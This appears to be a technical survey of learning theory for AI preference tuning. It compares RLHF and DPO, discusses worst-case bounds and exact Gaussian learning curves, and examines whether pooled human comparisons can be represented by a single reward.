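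The guarantee assumes a linear reward, a KL penalty and n training prompts. Its coverage condition requires the part of any response's features outside the directions in the training data to shrink as 1/n. Under these conditions, the tuned policy's shortfall on new prompts falls as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Simulations with 24 and 32 features showed the same rate.

The bound that Li and colleagues call dimension-free depends on dimension through its constant, which contains one over the smallest positive variance of the features. Features of limited length can't vary much in many directions at once, so this constant grows at least in proportion to the number of directions in which they vary. With n prompts, gradient ascent also needs about n² steps to reach the stated rate, and its stochastic version needs about n⁴. For 10,000 prompts that is 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ steps, far more than anyone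 would run.

The analysis also assumes the learner has the true rewards, so it covers how well a policy generalizes from some prompts to others, but not the case where the reward comes from noisy comparisons.

### When DPO needs more comparisons than RLHF

In an ordinary linear model, where the policy picks a whole response at once, RLHF and DPO estimate the same weights and need the same amount of data. Shi, Zhou and colleagues find a difference between the two methods when the policy writes one token at a time (*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, 2025).

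In Shi and colleagues' example, responses have two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k of its d features. Because so few features matter, a reward model trained with a penalty that favours zero weights has a mean square error in reward gaps of at most order √(k log d / n). A DPO policy has to learn the right probability for the first token, which depends on that token's reward and also on the quality of the continuations the reference policy tends to write after it. This extra term can depend on all d features, and Shi and colleagues prove that DPO's error is then at least of order d/n.

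These two bounds separate the methods only for moderate n, because √(k log d / n) falls more slowly than d/n. Ignoring constants, they cross at n = d²/(k log d), which is about 200,000 comparisons for 4,096 features of which 10 matter. Beyond that, the theorem no longer shows that RLHF is better. In experiments that used GPT-2 Large, an old model, and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the separate reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

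With unlimited data, how RLHF compares with DPO depends on which network is too limited. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the ideal policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. Shi and colleagues found both patterns in their experiments, where they limited the policy in one case by freezing half of its layers and the reward model in the other by training only a small part of it.

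### Fast learning from consistent judges

*Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) shows how much a judge's consistency can matter. In the simplest case, a learner estimates the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 from n pairs of samples, and a judge always prefers the sample closer to the true mean. Each preference reveals which side of the pair's midpoint the mean is on, so the learner can confine the mean to the interval between the nearest midpoints on either side of it.

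Near the true mean, midpoints have a density of 1/√π per pair, so the interval has an average length of about 3.5/n. With 1,000 pairs, the average length is 0.0035, while the average of all 2,000 samples has a standard error of 0.022. If the verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model instead, they add only about 17% to the information in the samples, and the error still falls as 1/√n.

The perceptron calculations showed the same contrast between noiseless and noisy teachers, but this proof covers a broader class of problems. The proof is less precise in high dimensions. For Gaussian samples, the upper bound on the error is of order d^(3/2)/n and requires n to be well above d², while the lower bound is of order d/n. The rate also depends on the data, since midpoints must be common near the true mean. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are restrictive, and that comparisons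 collected in advance would not normally come from the distribution the learner is trying to find.

### A risk bound for DPO

In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that a Bradley-Terry model generated the verdicts. Their bound on how far DPO's logistic loss exceeds the lowest possible loss is a sum of separate errors. A larger network reduces the error from being unable to represent the best scores, but may increase the error from limited data. Another term measures how far the preferences are from fitting any single scale of value, and neither a larger network nor more data removes it.

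The bound also limits how often DPO shifts probability in the wrong direction between two responses. If the excess loss is at most E, DPO's accuracy on this measure is within √(2E) of the best possible, so guaranteeing a shortfall of at most five percentage points requires an E of at most 0.00125. If reward gaps never exceed 3 and sampling is the network's only source of error, the bound requires about 44 million comparisons to give this guarantee with 95% confidence.

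### A bound and an exact curve for the same problem

The cost of covering every distribution is easiest to see for a noiseless linear teacher. A standard PAC bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, any student that agrees with all n comparisons has an error of at most

(2/n) · [d log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ)],

where e is Euler's number. For large d the last term is negligible. The exact column below uses the large-sample formula for the max-margin student on Gaussian features.

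| Comparisons per feature | Bound for any distribution | Exact error, Gaussian features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 49% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 18% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 0.05% |

With fewer than about 29 comparisons per feature, or 120,000 for 4,096 features, the bound guarantees nothing better than guessing. Guaranteeing a 1% error takes about 2,800 comparisons per feature, while the max-margin student reaches that error with 50.

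Yet for a student with no training errors, the bound falls at nearly the right rate, as 1/α apart from a logarithmic factor. The bound that Aubin and colleagues considered falls more slowly, as 1/√α, but also covers students who misjudge some training comparisons. Martin and Mahoney likewise find that the smooth learning curve for a teacher with continuous weights is consistent with PAC theory.

Critics of these guarantees object more strongly when the teacher has binary weights, because the exact error then drops suddenly to zero. At 1.5 comparisons per feature, just above the jump, counting all 2^d possible teachers gives an upper bound of 37% on the error. The bound is correct but doesn't reveal that the error has already dropped to zero.

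Noise makes the difference in constants much larger. With 4,096 Gaussian features and unit signal strength, L is about 45 and B is 1, so the factor 1/γ² in the bound of Zhu and colleagues is about 10^39, while the corresponding factor in the exact large-sample formula is about 5. The bound's factor is so large because the bound has to cover datasets in which every pair is so unequal that the verdict is almost certain and carries almost no information. With Gaussian features, typical reward gaps are close to 1.

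A loose bound can make the less accurate method look better. When judges rank K responses, a learner can fit the ranking as a whole or split it into pairs. The error bound that Zhu and colleagues prove for fitting the whole ranking is larger than the one for pairs by a factor that includes K², which is 16 for four responses. But they also show that fitting the whole ranking is more accurate with enough data, and they attribute the discrepancy to a loose analysis.

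In return, the bounds handle problems that the simplest exact curves leave out. Those curves assume that all features have equal variance, so no direction is poorly covered and a single overlap summarizes how well the student ranks. The bound of Zhu and colleagues applies unchanged to the lopsided caution and length data, and it shows that length is the direction in which more comparisons would help.

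### Whether worst cases matter

The physicists reply that the worst distribution may never occur in practice. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) adds that the worst distribution can change with the sample size, so a bound may follow the upper edge of many learning curves without having the shape of any one of them. Suppose a rare kind of prompt makes up a share p of the data, and the student gets it wrong until it has seen one example. After n training examples, its expected error is about p·e^(−pn), which falls exponentially for any fixed p. But the worst p for a given n is 1/n, which gives an error of about 0.37/n, so a bound that covers every p can fall no faster than 1/n.

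The example in which C appears in a single comparison is similar, because C's share of the data shrinks as n grows. If C appeared in a fixed share of comparisons, maximum likelihood would eventually learn C's reward.

Defenders of worst-case analysis can answer that optimization changes which responses are typical. Even if the learned reward overrates only one response in 1,000, best-of-1,000 sampling draws at least one such response 63% of the time, and selects it if the overestimate is large enough. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that more capable models can exploit subtler flaws in a training objective, so a flaw that is harmless today may become harmful.

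This answer is persuasive about rare responses, but it does not make every worst case relevant. Optimization favours responses with high learned rewards, and their true rewards can also be high. In the linear Gaussian model, best-of-n improves the true reward for every n, even though the selected responses are very unusual. Pessimism can also reduce the true reward. If the fitted weights in the caution and length example happen to be correct, the pessimistic policy loses 0.5 of true reward by avoiding length. Whether pessimism is worth that loss depends on how large the reward errors are among the responses that optimization favours, which a worst-case bound does not measure.

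A developer can also get a guarantee by testing a finished model, without any theory of how it learned. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose describing the intended behaviour through many requirements, each with its own test cases and limit on acceptable loss, so that good results on ordinary cases can't make up for failures on rare ones. They measure a violation as the square of the loss above the limit, with losses between 0 and 1. Their simplest method needs about 3,500 new requirements and 70,000 test cases to estimate, to within 0.1 and with 95% confidence, how much worse a model does on new requirements than on those used in training. The result holds for any model and any distribution of test cases, but the new requirements must be a random sample from all those that matter. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people want.

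## The sceptics' case, and whether language-model features behave like Gaussian ones

A bound that holds for every distribution avoids the Gaussian assumption, but sceptics also complain that much theory explains things that do not matter in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar suggest that anyone building a real system should ask of a surprising effect, "is this phenomenon something I should be concerned with?" For several famous effects, they think the answer is no. Outside small algorithmic tasks, for example, researchers have produced grokking mainly by starting the network with weights much larger than usual. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork that would do just as well if trained alone. Experiments support it, but finding the subnetwork usually requires training the large network first, so it saves no work.

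The sceptics object to explanations made to fit one effect. As a parody, they show that the number of primes among a network's rounded parameters tracks the test error in examples of both double descent and grokking. The observation is true but useless, because it predicts nothing in any other setting.

### Double descent in a solved model

Double descent shows how a solved model fares by this standard. Suppose a student fits a linear reward to n noisy scores by least squares, using d features of equal variance. If several weight vectors fit perfectly, it takes the shortest. The true reward has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25. With α = n/d, the squared error in the reward is

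0.25·α/(1 − α) + (1 − α) for α below 1, and 0.25/(α − 1) for α above 1.

*Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (Li and Sonthalia, 2025) obtains this formula as a special case of a more general one. The last column below shows the result of adding a penalty on the squared length of the weights, using the best penalty strength for each α.

| Scores per feature | Error without a penalty | Error with the best penalty |
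| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 2.35 | 0.43 |
| 1.1 | 2.50 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Without a penalty, increasing the data from 0.5 to 0.9 scores per feature triples the error. When the number of scores n is close to the number of features d, the student can only just fit every score, and it needs very large weights to fit the noise. The same effect causes the peak in plots of double descent, which usually vary the number of parameters instead of the amount of data. A well-chosen penalty removes the peak.

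The sceptics are therefore right that a careful engineer need not worry about the peak. But the same calculation also gives the curve without a peak, which is what matters in practice. If a solved model's ordinary learning curves match those of real data, the model explains more than the peak. Martin and Mahoney, who defend very simple models, warn against broad claims about realistic networks, which have many more settings that can interact in complicated ways.

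### Why other data can give Gaussian curves

Real features are not Gaussian, but the difference may not affect a learning curve. In ridge regression, the error depends on the features only through their sample and population covariances and how the labels vary with them. Random matrix theory shows that the relevant properties of sample covariances are nearly the same for a wide range of distributions.

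For other losses, the argument relies on the student's score, w·x, being a sum of thousands of terms. By the central limit theorem, the score can be close to Gaussian even if no single feature is. This requires that no small group of features dominates the sum and that the features don't depend too strongly on a shared non-Gaussian factor. The fitted w must also avoid the unusual directions along which the data look far from Gaussian, which is hard to guarantee because w depends on the data.

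*Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021) solves a model in which the features can have any covariance, within technical limits, and the teacher can use different features from the student. The formulas depend on the variance of the student's features along each principal direction and on how much of the teacher's signal lies along that direction. The paper proves them for Gaussian features and convex losses. It also conjectures that a wide class of real data follows the same learning curves, and others have proved this for some special cases.

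When data form clusters, a mixture of several Gaussians may be a better substitute than a single one. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) extends universality to such mixtures, including for images made by a generative network. *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues, 2025) extends proofs of the replica formulas to non-convex losses that meet a stability condition, which an analyst can check from the formulas. Its theorem still assumes Gaussian features of equal variance.

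### Predicted and measured curves

Loureiro and colleagues tested their formulas on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures). They estimated the covariances from all 70,000 images in each set, then ran ridge regression on smaller samples. They did not have to guess the teacher's weights, because the formulas give the same prediction for every linear teacher that reproduces the labels. The predicted curves closely followed the measured ones, including the position of the double-descent peak, for fixed image features, random features and features from a trained network. The match got worse as the sample approached the whole dataset. In the theory the student eventually recovers the teacher exactly, but the error on real test images never reaches zero.

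Those predictions used the whole dataset, so a developer could not have made them before collecting it. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, needed only the training sample. They used generalized cross-validation, a formula from the 1970s that multiplies the training error by

1/(1 − k/n)², where k = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ).

Here λᵢ is the sample variance along the i-th principal direction and λ is the strength of the ridge penalty. A direction with variance far above λ adds almost 1 to k, and one with variance far below λ adds almost nothing, so k is roughly the number of directions the student has fitted. If k is 500 with 1,000 examples, the predicted test error is four times the training error.

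Wei and colleagues applied this to ResNet image networks on five datasets. Over 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the measured error, in both absolute and relative terms. The correlation between predicted and measured error was at least 0.979 on every dataset. A measure based on the length of the fitted weights, which many worst-case bounds use, was negatively correlated with the error.

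In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) applied a Gaussian theory to kernel regression, which fits a linear rule to a very large fixed set of nonlinear features. They used the covariance of the raw pixels and a breakdown of the target into Hermite polynomials to predict learning curves on CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet, three sets of colour photographs or photograph-like images. The predictions were worse for simpler data such as MNIST and tables of measurements, whose individual coordinates are further from Gaussian.

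### Where the Gaussian formulas fail

Nearly all of these successes concern squared error. Loureiro and colleagues found a clear mismatch on Fashion-MNIST when they used the same approach to predict the share of misclassified images. Their theory also failed for logistic regression when the student had to sort real CIFAR10 photographs into animals and other things, though it worked on artificial CIFAR10-like images from a generative network. With the real photographs, the distribution of the student's scores differed from the prediction, especially in the tails.

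These failures matter for preference learning because developers train reward models with a logistic loss and judge them by how many comparisons they get right. A small example shows that the covariance of the features does not determine this accuracy. Suppose every pair contains one refusal and one answer, people always prefer the answer, and the feature that distinguishes them differs by +3 or −3. The student gives a weight of 1 both to this feature and to an irrelevant one whose difference is a standard Gaussian. It misorders a pair only if the irrelevant difference outweighs the 3, which happens 0.13% of the time. If the relevant difference were Gaussian with the same standard deviation, many pairs would be near-ties and the student would misorder 10% of them, even though the squared error in the reward would be the same.

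*Are Gaussian data all you need?* (2023) gives conditions under which a mixture of clusters has the same errors as a single Gaussian. If the clusters share one covariance, even a small correlation between their centres and the teacher's weights makes the errors differ. Comparisons avoid this problem when the clusters come from the topic of the prompt and the topic shifts the features of both responses equally, because the shift cancels in the difference. When the two responses fall in different clusters, such as refusals and answers, the difference between the clusters remains, and people often care about those distinctions. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) studies a related failure in data built from linear combinations of hidden factors.

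Heavy tails can also change the curve. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) compares distributions with the same means and covariances, and finds that a classifier's performance generally depends on their higher moments too. Suppose a student uses Hebb's rule to learn from a noiseless teacher, and the difference vectors point in random directions, but 90% are a third of the usual length and 10% are three times the usual length. Their covariance is unchanged. The signal in Hebb's sum is proportional to the average length, which falls to 0.6, while the noise depends on the average squared length, which stays at 1. The student therefore needs 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. Rescaling every difference to the same length restores the Gaussian curve, because a noiseless verdict does not depend on length.

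### A few dominant directions

If one direction has far more variance than the others, w·x is no longer a sum of many small terms, and any non-Gaussian behaviour along that direction carries over to the score. A dominant direction also changes the curve even when the data are Gaussian.

Li and Sonthalia work out this case for the shortest weight vector that fits all the data. Let every direction have variance 1, except for one with variance 1 + γ. Let there be c features per example, with c above 1. If the labels have no noise and the reward depends only on the dominant direction, with a weight of 1, their formula simplifies to

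squared error = (1 − 1/c) · (1 + γ) · c²/(c + γ)².

With ten features per example, the error rises from 0.90 when γ is 0 to 2.5 when γ is 10, then falls to 0.75 when γ is 100 and 0.09 when γ is 1,000. Li and Sonthalia call overfitting catastrophic when the error grows without limit as c increases. Here that happens when γ grows with c, but more slowly than c². They find it surprising that a stronger signal can increase the error.

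This is less worrying for a reward model, because rankings do not depend on the scale of the reward. The error is better measured as a share of the true reward's variance, which is 1 + γ and so grows as the direction gets stronger. That share falls from 90% to 22%, then to 0.7% and 0.01%.

Which directions the reward depends on matters more. If it depends only on the other directions, the error stays at 0.90 however large γ is. Two tasks with the same features and the same number of examples can therefore have very different learning curves. The effect of a dominant direction is harder to predict when the model is misspecified, so that the reward depends on the dominant component with a different strength from the rest. In that case, if the dominant component has as much total variance as the rest combined, moving more of the reward onto it helps only when the ratio of the two strengths lies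 between 1/c and 2 − 1/c.

### Counting the directions that matter

Unequal variances also make the sample ratio misleading, because n/d counts a direction with almost no variance as a full dimension. An effective dimension corrects for this. Karkada and colleagues use

(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances),

which equals d when all the variances are equal and approaches 1 when a single one dominates.

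The earlier example has 40,960 comparisons and 4,096 features, so α is 10. If the variance along the i-th principal direction is proportional to 1/i, the variances add up to 8.9 and their squares to 1.64, so the effective dimension is 48 and the sample ratio is about 850.

The quantity k from cross-validation is another effective dimension, and it gives a different answer. It is about 370 with a penalty of 0.01 and about 1,600 with a penalty of 0.001, which makes the ratio 110 and 25 respectively. k grows as the penalty weakens because the student fits more low-variance directions, so the effective dimension depends on both the features and the learning method. For logistic regression without a penalty, the sizes of the variances make no difference, because the student can undo any rescaling of the features. The threshold for finite weights therefore doesn't change, since it depends only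 on the number of directions with nonzero variance.

An effective dimension also doesn't show which directions the reward depends on. Wei and colleagues found that the variances in their ResNets fell off more slowly after pretraining, so the effective dimension was higher, contrary to the common view that pretraining helps by giving a network low-dimensional features. The pretrained features worked better because the labels depended mostly on the directions with high variance. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the error with random features fell as n^(−0.014), so doubling the data reduced it by 1%. With pretrained features it fell as n^(−0.124), so doubling the data reduced it by 8%. Predictions based on the variances and this alignment gave exponents of −0.016 and −0.128.

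### What is known about language-model features

Apparently no one has published a test that puts the covariance of a language model's reward features into an exact formula and compares the learning curve it predicts with a measured one. The nearest evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activations without changing the model.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) cites earlier findings that most of the variance in pretrained language models' features lies in a few top components. In *Optimal Representation Size*, Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) found that the variances in Pythia, a family of small language models, roughly follow a power law. They also solved a two-stage model in which the learner finds the m directions with the most variance in unlabelled data, then fits a linear rule to labelled data using only those directions.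 According to their formulas, a small m is usually best when there is plenty of unlabelled data but few labels, whereas with many labels it is best to keep almost all the directions.

Pythia showed a similar pattern on a task of judging whether film reviews are positive. With 2,000 labelled examples, versions with more pretraining did best with a smaller m, and with more labels it was best to keep nearly all directions. Corrupting some of the labels lowered the best m, again as predicted. These results match the predictions only in whether the best m rises or falls. The formulas assume a single dominant direction rather than a power law, and Njaradi and colleagues did not use them to calculate Pythia's accuracy.

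Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured whole learning curves, with 32 to a million labels and 20 language models. Their probes detect things like false statements and harmful requests. The measure of error is the chance that a probe scores a random negative example above a random positive one, which makes it a close relative of generalization error. For a probe that reads all layers of the Qwen2.5 models, the error on true and false statements follows

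E = E₀ + (0.5 − E₀) · B/(B + D√N),

where D is the number of labels, N is the model's size in billions of parameters and B is 3,400. The floor, E₀, falls from about 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.056 for the largest.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, this probe has 100,352 weights, but by the formula about 1,300 labels reduce its error to 0.30, halfway from chance to the floor. If the features were Gaussian with equal variance, even the best linear student would get 46% of such pairs wrong with that many labels. The useful information must lie in far fewer directions than there are weights, so the equal-variance curves predict this probe's error poorly.

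The shape of the curve is closer to the theory. For large D, the distance to the floor shrinks as 1/D, as it does for a linear student of a noiseless judge with a fixed bias. A simpler probe applies logistic regression to one layer at the last word, so it resembles a reward head more closely. But it approaches its floor more slowly, roughly as D^(−0.6). Wu and Wei chose their formula because it fitted well, and did not derive it from the covariance of the activations.

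Their work also partly supports the sceptics. Formulas fitted to the smaller models in a family predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. A developer who only wants a forecast may do better with such a formula than with an exact theory whose assumptions are in doubt.

### Frozen features and moving ones

Reward models often end in a small linear head, as Nathan Lambert (2025) notes in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The exact theory fits these models if developers train only the head, but full fine-tuning also changes the features.

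Wei and colleagues measured how much this matters for images. They tested a linear rule on the frozen last layer, full fine-tuning, and a linearized network. The linearized network's features are the derivatives of the original network's output with respect to every parameter, so it captures the effect of small changes throughout the network but is still a linear model with fixed features. The table gives the error on test images.

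| Dataset and network | Frozen last layer | Linearized network | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 14.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 33.9% | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 9.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 33.7% | 21.3% | 15.3% |

A linear model on the frozen last layer makes about two to three times as many errors as full fine-tuning. The linearized network, whose error cross-validation predicted so well, closes between 66% and 83% of that gap. A linear theory can therefore account for much of what fine-tuning achieves, but only if it uses the derivatives as features instead of the last layer.

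No one seems to have made a similar comparison for reward models. The evidence that Simon and colleagues cite for fine-tuning suggests that preference tuning might stay close to the linearized regime. If it does, the number of features equals the number of parameters. With 40,960 comparisons and 7 billion parameters, the sample ratio would then be about 0.000006 comparisons per parameter, and the learning curve would depend almost entirely on the effective dimension and on where the reward lies.

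When the features change more than that, the theory can still describe each stage separately. Loureiro and colleagues saved the features of a network after 0, 5, 50 and 200 passes through a set of artificial images. For each version, their formulas correctly predicted how well a new last layer would learn. Early in training, the features were worse than the random ones the network had started with. The formulas could not have predicted this in advance, because they take the covariance of each version's features as an input. The models of feature learning discussed earlier describe how features change, but only for much simpler rewards.

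Training can also change the sample ratio without adding any data. In the Fashion-MNIST network, the 2,352 features initially varied in 2,352 independent directions, but after 200 training passes they varied in only 380, so the ratio for 2,352 images rose from 1 to 6.2. The formulas matched the measured errors at each stage, but the network had already trained on the whole dataset, including the images Loureiro and colleagues used to test the new last layer. A reward model, by contrast, has to score responses that weren't used to train its features.

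## Whether human comparisons come from a single scale of value

In the models discussed so far, a single reward underlies every comparison, even when the judge is noisy or biased. But developers pool judgements from many people, who may want different things, and even one person's choices may not fit a single scale.

### Two teachers with different values

Suppose half of the comparisons come from a noiseless teacher with weights t₁ and half from another with weights t₂, where t₁ and t₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. The teachers disagree on half of all pairs, and nobody records which teacher judged which pair. The average term in Hebb's sum Σ yx is (m/2)(t₁ + t₂), so with unlimited comparisons the student's weights point halfway between the teachers', 45 degrees from each, and the student disagrees with each teacher on 25% of new comparisons. Logistic regression gives the same direction,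 because swapping the two teachers leaves the data unchanged.

This student matches 75% of new verdicts, which is the maximum possible. It agrees with the teachers whenever they agree with each other, but when they disagree, the verdict depends on which of them happens to be judging. A developer could easily attribute the other 25% to noise.

The average term has length m/√2 instead of m, so finding the average takes twice as many comparisons as finding a single noiseless teacher. The error against each teacher is 39% with one comparison per feature, 29% with ten and 25.5% with a hundred. If one teacher supplies 70% of the verdicts, the student ends up disagreeing with that teacher on 13% of pairs and with the other on 37%. If the teachers rank every pair in opposite order and judge equally often, each verdict is equally likely to go either way and the student learns nothing.

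Disagreement between the teachers leaves a pattern in the student's errors that random noise does not. The student's prediction fails only where the teachers disagree, which happens where the feature difference is larger along t₁ − t₂ than along t₁ + t₂. Among these failures, the feature difference therefore has variance 1.64 along t₁ − t₂, compared with 1 in unrelated directions. If the student has already learned the average direction, a standard result on random matrices implies that t₁ − t₂ can be distinguished from sampling noise once there are about ten comparisons per feature. A student with two weight vectors could then recover both teachers.

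### Many judges of one truth

Older exact models with several teachers treat them as imperfect observers of the same truth. Miyoshi and Okada (2006), in *Statistical Mechanics of Online Learning for Ensemble Teachers*, give K teachers the same overlap R_B with a true teacher and an overlap q with each other. A linear student learns from their numerical outputs in turn. If it takes very small steps, its overlap with the truth settles at

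R = R_B / √(q + (1 − q)/K).

Let R_B be 0.7. If the teachers' errors are independent, q is 0.49, and the student's overlap rises from 0.70 with one teacher to 0.86 with three and 0.95 with ten. If the teachers share many errors, so that q is 0.8, the overlap never exceeds 0.78. When the learning rate is above 1, the student moves too far toward each teacher in turn, and having more teachers, or more varied ones, makes it perform worse.

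With unlimited comparisons from noiseless judges, the same formula applies to Hebb's rule, because the rule also averages the judges' weights. Setting K = 2, q = 0 and R_B = 0.71 gives an overlap of 1. This is the earlier two-teacher problem, except that the average is now treated as the truth. Learning the average is a success if the judges are imperfect observers of one value, but if they want different things, the average is a compromise that suits neither of them.

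### What real judgements look like

Disagreement between annotators is weak evidence against a single scale. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), cites an agreement score of about 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If A and B win equally often, two annotators with this score give the same verdict on 82.5% of pairs. But a Bradley-Terry teacher with a single scale would also give the same verdict twice on 82.5% of pairs if its reward gaps were typically about 4. At unit signal strength, where the gaps are typically about 1, the figure would be only 59%.

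Inconsistent patterns across three or more items are better evidence against a single scale. Suppose each item has one score, and a judge picks the item whose score plus independent random noise is higher. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this property on seven language models. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people in Moral Machine dilemmas, which ask whom a runaway car should hit. Each set had 50 items. In nearly all cases, the violations were too large to be noise around a single ordering, even when the prompt wording and the order of the options were fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before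 a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry orderings and tested it on held-out pairs. The mixture predicted outcomes clearly better than a single ordering for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives, but little or no better for jokes and populations. Human judgements of the moral dilemmas also split into three orderings. One that protects children and pregnant women accounted for 59%, one that protects doctors and executives at their expense accounted for 26%, and a third made up the rest.

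A model can show several orderings without having several sets of values. The mixture also improved predictions about half-lives, which have correct answers. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about Denver's population. The number of orderings is also a poor guide by itself. OLMo 3 7B appeared to have nearly five for city populations, a task on which the mixture barely improved predictions. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could produce similar patterns. None of the four tasks involves the comparisons of chatbot answers that developers use for tuning.

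### When a reward can represent the preferences

The simplest obstacle to a single reward is a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. If each response had a single reward, the differences A − B, B − C and C − A would add up to zero. But in a Bradley-Terry model each difference equals the log-odds of winning, which is ln 2 for all three pairs, so they would have to add up to about 2.08 instead of zero. A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same example of a cycle.

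The condition is weaker if a reward only has to agree with the majority on every pair. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, show that such a reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. They also prove that with three or more judges, the chance of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. If three judges rank responses at random, any trio of responses forms a cycle with probability 1/18. A set of 150 responses can be split into 50 separate trios, so it contains a cycle with probability of at least 94%.

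Most trios are still consistent, so this harms reward models less than it might seem. The cycles in the theorem come from having a small, fixed panel of judges. The theorem assumes that each judge picks a favourite with probability proportional to the responses' hidden utilities u, then picks the next from those that remain, and so on. A randomly chosen judge therefore prefers A to B with probability u_A/(u_A + u_B), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with reward ln u. If a different person judged each comparison, a single reward would fit perfectly.

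A reward can reproduce the win probabilities exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, connect this condition to how the data arise. The Bradley-Terry model holds if, for each prompt, the chosen response comes from one distribution and the rejected response comes independently from another. A response's reward is then the log-ratio of its probabilities under the first and second distributions. They suggest that strong dependence between the chosen and rejected responses, as when someone writes the better one by editing the worse one, is a warning sign that the model doesn't hold. Such dependence doesn't prove this, because chosen and rejected responses will also be dependent when a judge follows the model exactly but sees only pairs of similar length.

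The features determine which cycles a student can detect, because the student has to treat responses with identical features as one. Dong and colleagues split the excess loss into information that the features discard and inconsistency that no reward can fit. They show that richer features reduce the discarded information but expose more inconsistency. In their experiments, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. But adding features cannot worsen the best possible fit, since a student can always ignore them, so the intermediate optimum must come from limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the reward.

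### What a Bradley-Terry fit recovers

Maximum likelihood returns a reward even when none fits. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, it returns the reward whose win probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. In their simulations with 131,072 comparisons, the fitted reward was about equally close to this target whether the Bradley-Terry assumption was true or false. But the average error in the win probabilities was 6.6 percentage points when the assumption was false, compared with 2.8 when it was true.

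If every response has its own reward, setting the derivative of the likelihood to zero makes each response's expected number of wins equal its actual number. When all responses face opponents from the same distribution, the rewards therefore rank them by average win rate, known as the Borda count. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves this for DPO, building on earlier work by Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues.

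The Borda order can differ from the order of average reward. In one example, a third of users give long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. Another third swap the rewards for long and short summaries, and the rest give medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries both have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have an average of 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with either, so DPO favours them.

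The result also depends on which responses each response is compared with in the data. In another example with two equal groups and three responses, raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal when they modelled a Pew survey of 5,101 people about buying electric cars. More data does not remove the reversal, because changing the shares changes the target being estimated.

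No loss function can recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B. A wins half the time, and the average difference in reward is 0. Now suppose a quarter of people rate A 5 points higher and the rest rate B 0.68 points higher. A still wins half the time, but its average reward is 0.74 points higher. Shirali and colleagues prove that the problem is general, and show that knowing which pairs of comparisons came from the same person allows a first-order correction.

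### When the link function is unknown

Even if everyone shares one reward, the logistic curve may be the wrong link function (the function that turns reward gaps into win probabilities). Suppose people choose at random 10% of the time and follow the logistic curve otherwise. A response that is 6 better than a reference response then wins 94.8% of the time, and one that is 1 better wins 70.8%. Fitting a plain logistic curve to these rates gives gaps of 2.90 and 0.89, so the large gap appears to be about three times the small one instead of six times. Changing τ doesn't fix this, because it rescales both gaps equally.

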